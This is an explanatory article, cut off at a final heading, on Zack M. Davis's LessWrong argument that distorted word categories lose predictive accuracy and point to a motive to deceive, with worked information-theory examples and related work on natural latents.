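# "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception": the argument that distorted definitions point to a motive to mislead

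## The essay and the dispute it answered

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* is an essay in the philosophy of language that Zack M. Davis posted on 8 January 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. It concerns the boundaries of words, meaning which things a word covers and which it leaves out. Davis argues that listeners make worse guesses about the things a word names when its boundary is contorted than when it is compact. A speaker who insists on the contorted boundary gives up accuracy, presumably to gain something else, which Davis thinks is usually a false belief in the listener or the speaker. Davis calls the first case deception and the second wireheading, which in this debate means making one's picture of the world look good instead of making it accurate. Deception in this sense needs no conscious plan. A signal is deceptive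 if it takes the form it does because the sender benefits when the receiver predicts wrongly.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was a critic, though people sometimes mistakenly name him as the essay's author. In November 2019 he objected that category boundaries should ultimately be judged by their consequences. Davis later accepted this objection, and the essay thanks Demski for discussion and feedback.

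The essay is the sequel to *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, which Davis posted in April 2019. Both build on *A Human's Guide to Words*, a 2008 series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose writing LessWrong formed around. The dispute behind them began with an argument about gender categories. Davis meant the philosophy to be separate from that argument, and wrote under *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that it "shouldn't be 'political'".

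### Boundaries as a free choice

The view that Davis set out to refute starts from the true premise that no fact of nature settles what the sound "fish" has to mean. Ancient sailors wanted a word for the finned, swimming creatures they saw in the sea, and one that covered salmon, guppies, sharks and dolphins served them well. A biologist who sorts animals by descent wants a different word. Defenders of free definition argue that each definition only gives a list of animals, and a list can't be false. They conclude that nobody makes an error by defining a word in an unusual way, and that the choice depends on what the person choosing it values.

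Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read on LessWrong, gave this view its best-known form in a 2014 essay, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*. He compares someone choosing a definition to a diplomat who must make trade-offs when drawing a border. "There is no one correct border between Israel and Palestine", he writes in a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Borders Are Subjective*.

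Davis imagines an opponent working through the comparison. Suppose Gaza and the West Bank are to belong to Palestine, and Tel Aviv and the southern city of Eilat to Israel. A strip of land joining Gaza to the West Bank would cut Tel Aviv off from Eilat, and a strip joining the two Israeli cities would cut Gaza off from the West Bank. One of the states has to be in two pieces, and geometry doesn't determine which, so the diplomat can only weigh who will be angry and who will be inconvenienced.

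The opponent says that language is like this too. It draws on the structure of the world, but that structure leaves many choices open, and only consequences can settle them. The opponent agrees that much of a category's usefulness comes from matching reality, and would not accept a million units of awkwardness for one modest moral gain. But they would accept one unit, and they see no rule of reasoning that forbids it. Alexander later added a similar note to the 2014 essay, saying that the consequences to be weighed include confusion and openings for deceptive rhetoric.

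### What a category predicts

Davis agrees that the sailors' word was fine for sailors, and that no single true boundary makes every other one wrong. But Davis denies that a boundary can be right while capturing no statistical structure at all.

The argument represents each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature an object can have, such as length, weight or body temperature. Davis calls this configuration space. Yudkowsky called it Thingspace, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Thingspace* page, an index of posts that use the idea, lists both of Davis's essays. Features tend to occur together, so the points form clusters of similar objects. On this account, a category is a model that uses these clusters to make predictions. One infers an object's cluster from the features one has seen, then predicts its unseen features from the cluster.

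Dolphins belong to two clusters, depending on which dimensions one looks at. Somebody who has never seen a dolphin and hears that it lives in water can correctly guess that it has fins and a streamlined body, but would be wrong to guess that it lays eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. In Davis's toy example, the point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) is close to (1, 2, 2, 1) in the first two coordinates and close to (8, 9, 9, 10) in the last two. Neither grouping is a mistake. A speaker's interests may decide which coordinates matter, but they don't change where the points lie.

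LessWrong writers put this in terms of map and territory, where the map is somebody's model of the world and the territory is the world itself. A political map may leave out every mountain because its subject is governments, which is what its readers want to know about. A mapmaker might also leave Mount Everest off a map of mountains because his sister died climbing it. Both omissions come from what the mapmaker cares about, but the second falsifies the map's chosen subject.

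The opponent can reply that they can call dolphins fish and still predict everything about dolphins correctly. Davis answers with an example in which objects are described by three numbers. One cluster, called Foos, is around (1, 2, 3), and another, called Quuxes, is around (2, 4, 6). Someone redefines "Foo" to cover both clusters. Shown an object whose first number is 2, they call it a Foo but still predict 4 and 6 for the other two. Anyone who reasoned with the merged category would instead predict its averages, which for clusters of equal size are (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, and both would be wrong. To get 4 and 6, the speaker has to remember that objects with a 2 in first place have 4 and 6 after it, which means they are still using the old category of Quuxes without its name.

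This seems to me-proof as far as the speaker's own head goes: one cannot drop a distinction and still predict with it.

A listener has only the word to go on, so a merged label mostly harms the people who hear it. Davis doesn't claim that merging is always harmful. A short word for both clusters is useful for contrasting them with a distant third cluster.

Davis also argues that anyone who calls a definition arbitrary should be willing to settle it by flipping a coin. Nobody in these disputes is willing to do that, so each side has a reason for its preference. That is true, but it is a weak objection to an opponent who states the reason openly and thinks it is a good one.

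### The Vice President of Sorting

The most detailed example in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* is about a job title. A worker who has spent years in a factory sorting two invented kinds of object, bleggs and rubes, asks the boss, Bob, for a promotion. Bob makes the worker Vice President of Sorting. The duties, the hours (nine to five, Monday to Friday) and the pay ($9.50 an hour) stay the same. The worker still reports to Susan, the Senior Sorter, whom Bob has just made Senior Vice President.

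The worker feels cheated, but Bob can reply that nobody is hiding the unchanged pay. He can also argue that the title supports some predictions, as a good category should, because anyone who sees it on the employee roster can predict that it will be on the business cards.

To show what has gone wrong, Davis turns to information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To compute it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possible value by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that learning one variable tells you about another:

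I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title)

The last term is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose that every job has four features, each either high or low: the complexity of its tasks, its pay, its authority and the prestige of its title. Outsiders can see only the title when they decide where to apply. At first, each job's features are either all high or all low. Then many companies copy Bob, and half of the low jobs get high-prestige titles.

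| Complexity, pay and authority | Title | Share of jobs before | Share of jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1/3 |
| High | High | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, pay is low with probability 2/3 and high with probability 1/3, and title has the same split:

H(pay) = H(title) = ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

Title and pay always agree, so the pair is no more uncertain than either one alone, and H(pay, title) is also 0.918. The mutual information is therefore 0.918 + 0.918 − 0.918 = 0.918 bits, which means that knowing the title removes all the uncertainty about pay.

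After the change, pay has the split it had before. Title has the reverse split, one-third low and two-thirds high, which gives the same entropy. The pair, however, now has three equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits:

I(pay; title) ≈ 0.9183 + 0.9183 − 1.5850 ≈ 0.2516 bits

The titles have lost nearly three-quarters of their information about pay. A high title used to guarantee high pay. It now means a one-in-two chance of it, only a little better than the one-in-three chance for a job picked at random. A low title still guarantees low pay, which accounts for much of the remaining information. If the companies had renamed every low-paid job, all titles would be the same and would carry no information about pay.

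The numbers are invented, and real applicants can ask about the salary, so the size of the drop means little outside the example. The direction is more general, because assigning labels at random within a group can't make the label a better guide to pay. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors, so in 2021 Davis replaced it with expected squared error, the average squared distance between the best guess about an object and the truth.

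Bob's defence now looks "thin", to use Davis's word. The title, the roster and the business card do form a cluster, but only along the few dimensions that concern what is printed on things. People want to be vice presidents for the pay and authority that used to come with the title.

Davis notes that a shrewd employee can gain by using the title "Vice President" on a résumé to get a better job elsewhere. That works only while the next employer still assumes the title means what it used to, so the gain depends on someone else's mistaken prediction. Bob, however, believes the new titles are a kindness. The loss of 0.67 bits could result from fraud, but also from a boss trying to please people without thinking it through.

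Davis came back to the case in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* and added a complication. A job title that is a message about the job misleads, because it moves the hearer's expectations the wrong way, but it can't mislead anyone if it is just another feature of the job, as blueness is a feature of bleggs. Davis's answer is that words exist to carry messages, so one should usually treat a title as a message, and that changing names while leaving everything else alone is "probably deceptive". The "probably" is needed because everyone inside Bob's factory knows what the title really means, and the people it can fool are mostly outside.

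### Countries and categories

The remaining argument compares drawing category boundaries to a diplomat drawing national borders. Davis replies that the two have nothing in common except that both can be drawn as lines around an area. A national border shows which government commands the police and soldiers in a place, while a category boundary depicts a model used to infer unseen features from seen ones. Nobody uses a town's latitude to work out which country it is probably in, then uses the country to estimate its longitude. Someone could write a program to do this, but Davis can't think why anyone would want to. So although Alaska is separated from the rest of the United States without causing trouble, that doesn't justify a category with a detached piece.

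One commenter on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* found the post helpful overall but was disappointed by its treatment of national borders, because where a border runs is an important question and the essay had opened with it. Another reader of Davis's work objected that borders do track clusters if one picks the right variables. Instead of latitude and longitude, this reader proposed which organisation to call after a robbery, who sets that organisation's rules, what language people speak, what currency the shops take, and which phone companies are cheap.

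I think this objection succeeds against Davis's claim that the two kinds of line are unrelated.

Juneau, the capital of Alaska, is far closer to the Canadian town of Whitehorse than to anywhere in Ohio, yet its currency and policing are more like Ohio's. Measured along those dimensions, the United States is fairly compact. But the objection doesn't support the view that definitions can be chosen freely either, because the country's borders, the standard example of boundaries drawn for convenience, predict a good deal about the places inside them.

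Moving a national border changes the territory around it, whereas calling a dolphin a fish does not change the dolphin. When the United States bought Alaska from the Russian Empire, the laws and the police changed because the line had moved. A diplomat can weigh consequences when drawing a border because the new border becomes accurate once both sides enforce it. The analogy therefore holds best for words that work like borders, where people agree on a line and then act according to it.

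Davis had allowed for something close to this in 2019. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* noted, as a complication, that people may anchor a word to a point that is easy to agree on, even if the resulting category fits the data less well. An age of majority of eighteen, for example, doesn't mark a sudden jump in maturity, but everyone can check a date of birth. Such a boundary predicts less well than it might, but the people who adopt it aren't trying to deceive anyone.

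## The sorting factory: what a distorted category costs in prediction

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* returns to the Vice President of Sorting's factory to work out how much worse people guess when a category is badly drawn. The main character is now an engineer who must write software to replace the human sorters. Most of the objects are either bleggs, which are blue and egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium, or rubes, which are red cubes that contain no vanadium.

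Cameras and sensors reduce each object to three features. Blueness and "eggness" (how egg-shaped the object is) are scored from 0 to 7, and vanadium is either present or absent. That makes 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 combinations, and the engineer has a table with the probability of each one. The table is enough in principle, but a program with 128 separate cases would be hard to maintain. The vanadium scanner is also expensive to run, so the engineer would like to predict vanadium from colour and shape.

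Most of the probability is in two regions of the table, where blueness and eggness are both high or both low. Three categories reproduce the table exactly:

| Category | Share of objects | Blueness, and separately eggness | Vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blegg | 48% | 5, 6 or 7, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | Always |
| Rube | 48% | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | Never |
| Other | 4% | 0 to 7, all equally likely | Never |

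The third category is for camera faults and stray objects. Across all the objects, colour is a good guide to shape, because a blue object is probably a blegg and bleggs are egg-shaped. Among bleggs alone, an unusually blue one is no more egg-shaped than the rest. The features are independent once the category is known, so one can multiply their probabilities within each category and add up the results:

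P(blueness, eggness, vanadium) = Σ P(category) × P(blueness | category) × P(eggness | category) × P(vanadium | category)

The sum runs over the three categories, and the vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call this a naive Bayes model.

Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows an object with an eggness of 7. A quarter of bleggs have that score, as do an eighth of the "other" objects and no rubes. Bleggs make up 48% of all objects and "others" make up 4%, so the joint probabilities are 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12 and 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005, and the object is a blegg with probability 0.12/0.125 = 0.96. The engineer can use this to predict the colour, which the photograph doesn't show. A blueness of 6 has probability 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.485, scores of 5 and 7 have probability 0.245 each, and each lower score has probability 0.005.

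The model is also smaller than the table. The table needs 127 free numbers, since its 128 entries must add up to 1. Davis counts 57 for the model, but that includes entries fixed by the same rule. Counted the same way as the table, the model needs 47: two for the sizes of the categories, 21 each for blueness and eggness, and three for vanadium. The difference grows quickly with more features. A fourth feature with eight values would bring the table to 1,023 numbers and the model to 68.

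A category can also serve as a message between machines. When the classifier identifies a blegg, it sends a 28-byte label to the robot arm, which only has to pick the right bin. The label also goes to the drilling machine that extracts the vanadium, which sets its drills using its own model of bleggs. Neither machine needs the camera data, but the drilling machine's model has to refer to the same cluster as the classifier's. If the drilling machine were set up for an eggness between 0 and 2 whenever it received "blegg", the factory wouldn't work.

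### Why counting bits is not enough

Suppose the engineer redraws the boundary so that "blegg" also covers some of the rubes. Davis calls this distorted category blegg*. The new label still conveys one bit of information if it eliminates half the probability, no matter which half remains.

Davis illustrates this with a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 8. Learning whether it is odd or even cuts eight options to four, reducing the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, and so does learning whether it is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8). But someone who needs to know roughly how big the number is learns much more from "low" than from "odd", since an odd number could be 1 or 7.

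Expected squared error measures the difference. With no hint, the best guess is the average, 4.5, and the expected squared error is 5.25. If the number is even, the best guess is 5, which is off by 3, 1, 1 and 3 for the possible values 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the expected squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Odd numbers give the same result. If the number is low, the best guess is 2.5 and the error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25, and high numbers give the same result. Both hints provide one bit, but learning whether the number is even or odd cuts the error by about a twentieth, while learning whether it is low or high cuts it by about three-quarters.

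In the factory example, Davis adds up the squared errors in predicting blueness, eggness and vanadium, counting vanadium as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The expected squared error is 13.63 without a label, 1.38 with the natural labels, and 4.12 with the distorted ones.

Davis published the code for these figures under the username zackmdavis, in *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"*. Working the figures by hand gives the same results. Blueness has a variance of 0.5 among bleggs and among rubes, and 5.25 among the others, so on average it contributes 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5.25 = 0.69. Eggness contributes the same and vanadium nothing, for a total of 1.38. The distorted boundary keeps all the old blegg territory and adds a thin trail of cells down into the rubes' corner, where it includes objects with an eggness of 2 and a blueness of 1 or 2. These are 3/16 of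 the rubes, or 9% of everything on the conveyor belt. Adding up the errors under the three distorted labels gives 4.121.

Most of that error comes from blegg*. About 15% of the objects with this label are rubes, so an object labeled blegg* has an 83% chance of containing vanadium, whereas "blegg" used to guarantee it. The expected squared error for an object with the label rises from 1.0 to 6.1. Still, the distorted labels together remove 70% of the original error, compared with 90% for the natural ones, so a listener is much better off with the distorted labels than with none.

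The figure of 4.12 also applies only to a listener who knows where the new boundary runs. Someone who took the labels in their old sense would still guess that every "blegg" has a blueness and eggness of 6 and contains vanadium, and their expected squared error would be 4.74. Announcing the change therefore recovers less than a fifth of the loss, because a listener who knows that some "bleggs" are really rubes still can't tell which.

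### How much depends on squared error

One commenter on the essay objected that squared error gives no credit for conveying uncertainty. A maker of precise electronics who needs pure gold wants to know that a bar contains between 0.999 and 1.001 kg of gold and a gram of contaminants, not just that it contains about a kilogram of gold. The commenter suggested scoring a description by the logarithm of the probability it leads the listener to assign to the truth. This is equivalent to squared error if the listener's beliefs always form a bell curve of the same width, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its centre, but the two scores differ when the width varies.

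The choice matters a great deal in the factory. If the listener has to assign probabilities to exact combinations of features, the average log score is just the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Davis doesn't calculate this, but it follows from the probabilities in Davis's code:

| Measure | No label | Natural labels | Distorted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 13.63 | 1.38 | 4.12 |
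| Expected squared error, ignoring blueness | 6.94 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| Uncertainty about the exact features, in bits | 4.28 | 3.12 | 3.16 |

The distorted labels are three times as bad as the natural ones by squared error, but almost level with them by log probability. The commenter had conceded that squared error is better at discouraging labels that lump together things that behave differently. Davis also says in the essay that "a bit is a bit" for someone who only cares about the exact answer.

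So the case against the distorted category depends on small errors being better than large ones, which they usually are. As another comment pointed out, if 0.999 kg of gold will do and 1.001 kg will do, then so will 1.000 kg. But a further commenter imagined an exception in which objects with even eggness scores are tough and those with odd scores are soft. Someone setting a drill would then want the odd-or-even categories that did so badly above.

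Davis conceded the point in the comments. The number 2 is closer in size to 3 than to 12342, but if only parity matters, 2 is like 12342 and unlike 3. Davis wrote that the choice of feature "is doing all the work" in the example. The essay had already said that the metric, the rule for how far apart two objects are, is a choice that can depend on one's values. The middle row of the table is Davis's own illustration, for someone who doesn't care about colour, and the natural labels still do better there by about the same ratio. The factory result therefore depends on first choosing which features matter and how to measure closeness.

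### Summaries that make things independent

Davis wrote that squared error is standard but "pretty ad hoc", and that there ought to be a deeper theorem that makes the choice of metric as unimportant as the base of the logarithm in the definition of entropy. Davis was replying to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth's earlier essay on makeshift definitions, *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, imagines the statistician Karl Pearson proposing the square of the correlation coefficient as a measure of information.

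Wentworth answered that clusters in configuration space are a metaphor, because the world doesn't come with a standard set of axes. The mathematical idea behind the metaphor is conditional independence. A good concept is a summary that makes its instances independent of one another. The concept of a tree, for example, contains everything about particular trees that is relevant to other trees. No human knows all of it, but someone who did would learn nothing more about one tree by examining another.

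Wentworth also argued that such concepts are roughly discrete. If one summary makes the instances independent with as little extra information as possible, a slightly different summary won't do equally well. That would explain how two people can learn a word from a few examples and end up meaning the same thing by it. Wentworth uses the term "natural abstraction" for a summary that many different minds would converge on.

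Davis could see how an AI system might notice a cluster in a list of paired numbers, but asked how it would get the paired numbers, and whether it could just look for transformations of raw camera pixels that reveal patterns of conditional independence. "Roughly speaking, yes", Wentworth replied. The system would find features that make parts of the image independent, then higher-level features that make those features independent, and so on. Another commenter doubted that this was the whole explanation and suspected that people are born with rules about which features to look for.

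These were comments on a blog, and they contained no proofs. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supplied some. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as the factory model uses the category. Wentworth and David Lorell call a latent Λ *natural* over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
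- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, gives a simple example. Alice draws some random purple and green lines and sends a friend only the green ones, and the friend adds purple lines of their own. The two pictures share only the green lines. Given those lines, the rest of one picture doesn't help anyone guess the rest of the other, so the green lines satisfy mediation. They also satisfy redundancy, because anyone can read them off either picture.

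The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. X₁ and X₂ are independent once the mediating latent is known, so whatever they have in common must pass through it. A redundant latent can be worked out from either observation alone, so it consists entirely of what they have in common. The mediating latent must therefore contain the redundant one.

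Two agents can make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both satisfying mediation. If the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that latent is, so the first agent can translate the second's latent into its own.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only for natural latents. The second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as a latent, because conditioning on either one trivially makes the two independent. The first agent's latent has to be recoverable from each of them alone, so it has to satisfy redundancy.

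It follows that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, which is a version of Wentworth's claim about discreteness. This also supports a claim that *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* had only asserted, that a speaker and a listener can be confident they have learned the same concept of a dolphin because dolphins really do form a cluster.

If the conditions hold approximately, so do the theorems, and all errors are measured in bits, so no metric is needed. In the factory, blueness and eggness have 0.91 bits of mutual information with no label, none given the natural category, and 0.43 bits given the distorted labels. Some remains under the distorted labels because an object called a blegg* with an eggness of 2 is almost certainly a relabelled rube, and so isn't blue either. The distorted category therefore fails the mediation condition by a wide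 margin, even though it conveys nearly as many bits about the objects as the natural one.

The natural category is only approximately a natural latent. Because of the stray objects, shape alone leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the category, and so does colour alone. By the theorem, any other label that made colour and shape fully independent would leave at most twice that, 0.38 bits, of uncertainty about whether an object is a blegg, a rube or neither. That uncertainty is 1.20 bits before anything about the object is observed, so the bound is informative but fairly loose.

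Redundancy is a strict condition, and Wentworth and Lorell had trouble showing that it isn't too strict. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom determines whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. From either sign, you may be able to learn everything about the temperature that helps predict the other, but not the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent of this looser kind stochastic, and one that meets the strict condition deterministic. They wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. In the bathroom, the deterministic latent would be something like whether the room is warm enough to fog the mirror.

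Their 2025 proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step that they couldn't repair. Lorell posted a new proof in August 2026, found with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's, and later work reduced the multiplier to 96. Even at 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could become nearly a whole bit, enough to lose a two-way distinction like the one between bleggs and rubes. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true multiplier is about 2, which would make the result far more useful. The translation theorems don't depend on this proof.

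Natural latents give Davis much of the deeper theorem, at least for categories that link several features. They don't help with the number from 1 to 8, because it is a single observation with no other for it to be independent of. Whether "odd" or "low" is the better category still depends on what someone wants the number for. A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be computed with certainty from either of two observations, and the observations must be independent once that quantity is known.

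Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents already agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. In the factory, the colleague who built the camera software made that division by choosing blueness and eggness. Davis's question about where the paired numbers come from is still open.

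## The paid engineer and the gold seller: from a bad category to a motive

A category that predicts badly isn't by itself evidence of dishonesty, since people can draw a boundary carelessly or copy somebody else's. To get from the bad category to a motive, Davis has to answer an opponent who accepts all the factory's error figures but denies that they settle anything. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* gives this opponent a utility function (a scale for ranking outcomes) in which using the distorted boundary is itself worth more than the accuracy lost. The opponent concludes that anyone may use any definition if they accept the resulting loss of accuracy.

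Davis replies that one can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person values behaving that way. Such an explanation would fit anything the person did, so a utility function is informative only if it rules some behaviour out.

Davis's example is a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices under risk. A switch starts in the Off position, and at midnight somebody tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the game ends. If it lands heads, an AI system gets $100 if the switch is Off. If the switch is On, the system gets $110 unless a die comes up 6. Before midnight, the system pays a dollar to turn the switch On. The coin lands heads, and the system pays another dollar to turn the switch Off again. It has spent two dollars, and the switch is back where it started.

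No utility function over money fits these choices. If U is the value the system places on a sum, the first payment implies that ½U($100) < 5⁄12 U($110), and doubling both sides gives U($100) < ⅚U($110). The second payment implies the opposite.

The system might simply prefer switches to be Off after midnight, in which case it is achieving its goal, but that goal isn't money. An observer could check by watching it on a night when there is no game. If it prefers switches to be Off, it will still turn them off. If its goal is money but it overvalues certainty, it will leave the switches alone and make similar mistakes in other gambles. Davis would identify a speaker's goals in the same way, by looking at what their choice of labels achieves in many situations.

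### What the boundary pays

Suppose the engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays the supplier $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube, and it counts them by the classifier's labels, not by the metal it extracts. The engineer can make money by widening the definition of "blegg" to include some rubes.

Davis scores each set of labels by its expected squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, so a lower score is better. With the natural labels, the supplier earns 200 cents on 48% of objects and 100 cents on another 48%, an average of 144 cents per object. The distorted labels raise the average to about 155.7 cents. Nine of the extra cents come from counting some rubes, 9% of all objects, as bleggs, which earns the supplier an extra dollar on each. The rest comes from stray objects inside the new boundaries that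 the supplier couldn't charge for before.

| Labels | Expected squared error | Revenue per object, in cents | Error minus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.38 | 144.00 | −142.62 |
| Distorted | 4.12 | 155.69 | −151.57 |
| Always "blegg" | 13.63 | 200.00 | −186.37 |

The distorted labels beat the natural ones on this score. They add 2.74 units of error and 11.69 cents of revenue, so this holds as long as a cent counts for more than about 0.23 units of error. Davis counts it as one unit and jokes about not knowing what units the score is in.

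Changing the weight on revenue produces a continuum of scores. It runs from counting only accuracy, where the natural categories do well, to counting only revenue, where the best program answers "blegg" every time and so gives the factory no information. Davis regards that last case as pure deception and the points in between as partial deception.

But always answering "blegg" (the last row of the table, which Davis doesn't calculate) does better than the distorted boundary on Davis's own score. The distorted boundary is never the best of the three, whatever a cent is worth. The natural labels score best when a cent is worth less than about 0.22 units, and the constant label scores best above that. One better compromise would be to call only the stray objects "bleggs", which would bring in 8 extra cents and add 0.5 to the error.

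Davis says the engineer shouldn't answer "blegg" every time because someone would notice and fire the engineer. But the score includes no penalty for getting caught. With that penalty added, a partly distorted boundary makes sense, because the labels have to stay accurate enough for the factory to keep trusting them. This helps Davis's argument, since the boundary might be useful to somebody with something to hide but would be useless to somebody who cared only about accuracy and revenue.

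The profit also depends on the factory's managers not knowing which objects the new "blegg" covers. If they knew, they could cut the price from $2 to about $1.80 and pay the supplier no more than before. Swapping the two prices would reveal the engineer's motive, because an engineer who was after the money would start calling bleggs "rubes", while one who really loved the odd boundary would leave it alone.

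This doesn't rule out someone preferring an odd boundary for its own sake. Davis asks where such a preference would come from and finds the financial explanation much more plausible. That is reasonable for the engineer, whose side income is part of the story. In an ordinary dispute about a word, one would first have to find a comparable motive, and some odd boundaries have innocent causes.

### Forty gold bars and a strange invoice

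The opponent thinks Davis has just conceded the argument, because the distorted category serves the engineer's goals just as the natural one serves the factory's, and no rule of rationality forbids the engineer to choose it. Davis agrees, but "only in the sense that there's no rule of rationality against lying!" Deception can be the rational choice for somebody with certain goals, but Davis wants them to recognise it as deception when deciding whether to do it.

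To show that the two are alike, Davis imagines a seller who delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with an invoice for 60 gold and 20 silver. The buyer can't examine the metal until later. In one version, the seller is lying, and such lies are so common there that a third of all supposed gold turns out to be silver. In the other, the seller uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. In both versions, the buyer is disappointed but not surprised.

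The label carries the same information about the metal in both versions. Before reading the invoice, the buyer thinks each bar is equally likely to be gold or silver, which is one bit of uncertainty. A bar labeled "silver" is certainly silver, but a bar labeled "gold" is gold with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits. Three-quarters of the bars are labeled "gold", so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. The label therefore provides 0.311 bits, compared with the full bit an accurate invoice would provide.

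Davis concludes that reserving the right to lie about a category some percentage of the time is functionally the same as adopting a new category that misclassifies that percentage of things.

That is true only if the buyer can't see the serial numbers. If they can, and half the gold bars have odd numbers, then under the announced definition a "gold" bar with an even number must be gold, because the seller relabels only odd-numbered silver. The 40 "gold" bars with odd numbers are half gold and half silver. The buyer is uncertain about only those 40 of the 80 bars in total, so the label and the number together provide 0.5 bits per bar. If the seller picks the bars to lie about at random, the numbers don't help and the buyer still gets 0.311 bits.

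One commenter on the essay made a similar point about the word "book." If someone announces that "book" will also cover vegan chocolate bars, listeners know roughly what to expect. But if it will also cover a few random, unspecified things, listeners can't tell what those are or whether they're dangerous, and the speaker could change the list from day to day without contradicting the announcement. Misclassifying things by a fixed rule is therefore often less harmful than lying at the same rate.

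A different commenter asked how a category could be deceptive if the speaker is honest about its boundary, since the listener may get less information than they would like but can still work out the right probabilities. Davis replied, apparently in July 2025, agreeing that whether a label is a lie depends on what people take it to mean, but asking whether an ordinary lie also stops being deceptive once the listener has allowed for how often the speaker lies. If knowing the seller's odd definition excuses the seller, knowing how often a liar lies should excuse the liar too.

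### When everyone expects the lie

Davis (2020), in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, had already considered that problem using a sender–receiver game. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, which the receiver uses to guess the state. A signal means whatever the receiver infers from it. Davis provisionally calls a signal deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state and benefits the sender.

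In the example, a firefly explores a new patch of forest. The patch contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predatory firefly of another species with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means that a mate is certain to be there. Then the predators start to imitate the flash. A firefly that sees a predator's flash lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, flies over and gets eaten, which is deception by Davis's definition.

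Over many generations, the prey species adapts. Mates are twice as common as predators and both flash, so a flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability that the prey assigns to a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the signal no longer counts as deceptive, although the predator is doing what it did before. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this result. Davis thinks it leaves out something important about why the predator flashes.

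Commenters on the post suggested that the definition uses the wrong probability. The flash also raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, which is why the prey approaches. In one commenter's example, somebody is looking for an object equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of the witnesses are helpful, and the rest point the seeker in the opposite direction. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker knows how common hostile witnesses are, so the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way.

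Squared error, the measure used in the factory example, gives a more sensible result here. If the four possible places are each one unit from the seeker, the seeker's best guess before asking is the centre, with a squared error of 1. After hearing "south", the best guess moves a third of a unit south. It is then 4/3 of a unit from the object, with a squared error of 1.78. The lie makes the guess worse even though the seeker expected some witnesses to lie.

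Similarly, when the invoice calls a silver bar "gold", a buyer who knows the seller's definition lowers the probability that the bar is silver from 1/2 to 1/3, but raises the probability that it is silver and odd-numbered from 1/4 to 1/3. Learning the label of an openly defined category can't make the exact true case less likely, because the category always includes that case. But the label can still mislead the buyer about the one feature they are paying for.

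Mariven (2026), in *A Criteron for Deception*, proposes a test that gives a similar answer. A speaker deceives a listener if the speaker expects the statement to make the listener more surprised by the truth. If surprise is measured as the logarithm of one over the probability, the buyer's surprise at finding silver rises from 1 bit to 1.58 for each of the 20 mislabelled bars. Averaged over all 80 bars, surprise falls by 0.311 bits. So if the truth in question is which metal a bar is, the seller deceives the buyer about the mislabelled bars, even though the invoice is informative overall.

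An honest speaker can also cause a wrong update. For example, someone who hears that a penguin is a bird will become more confident that it flies. Davis's requirement that the sender benefit from the mistake separates the gold seller from the person talking about penguins.

### Borrowing an old meaning

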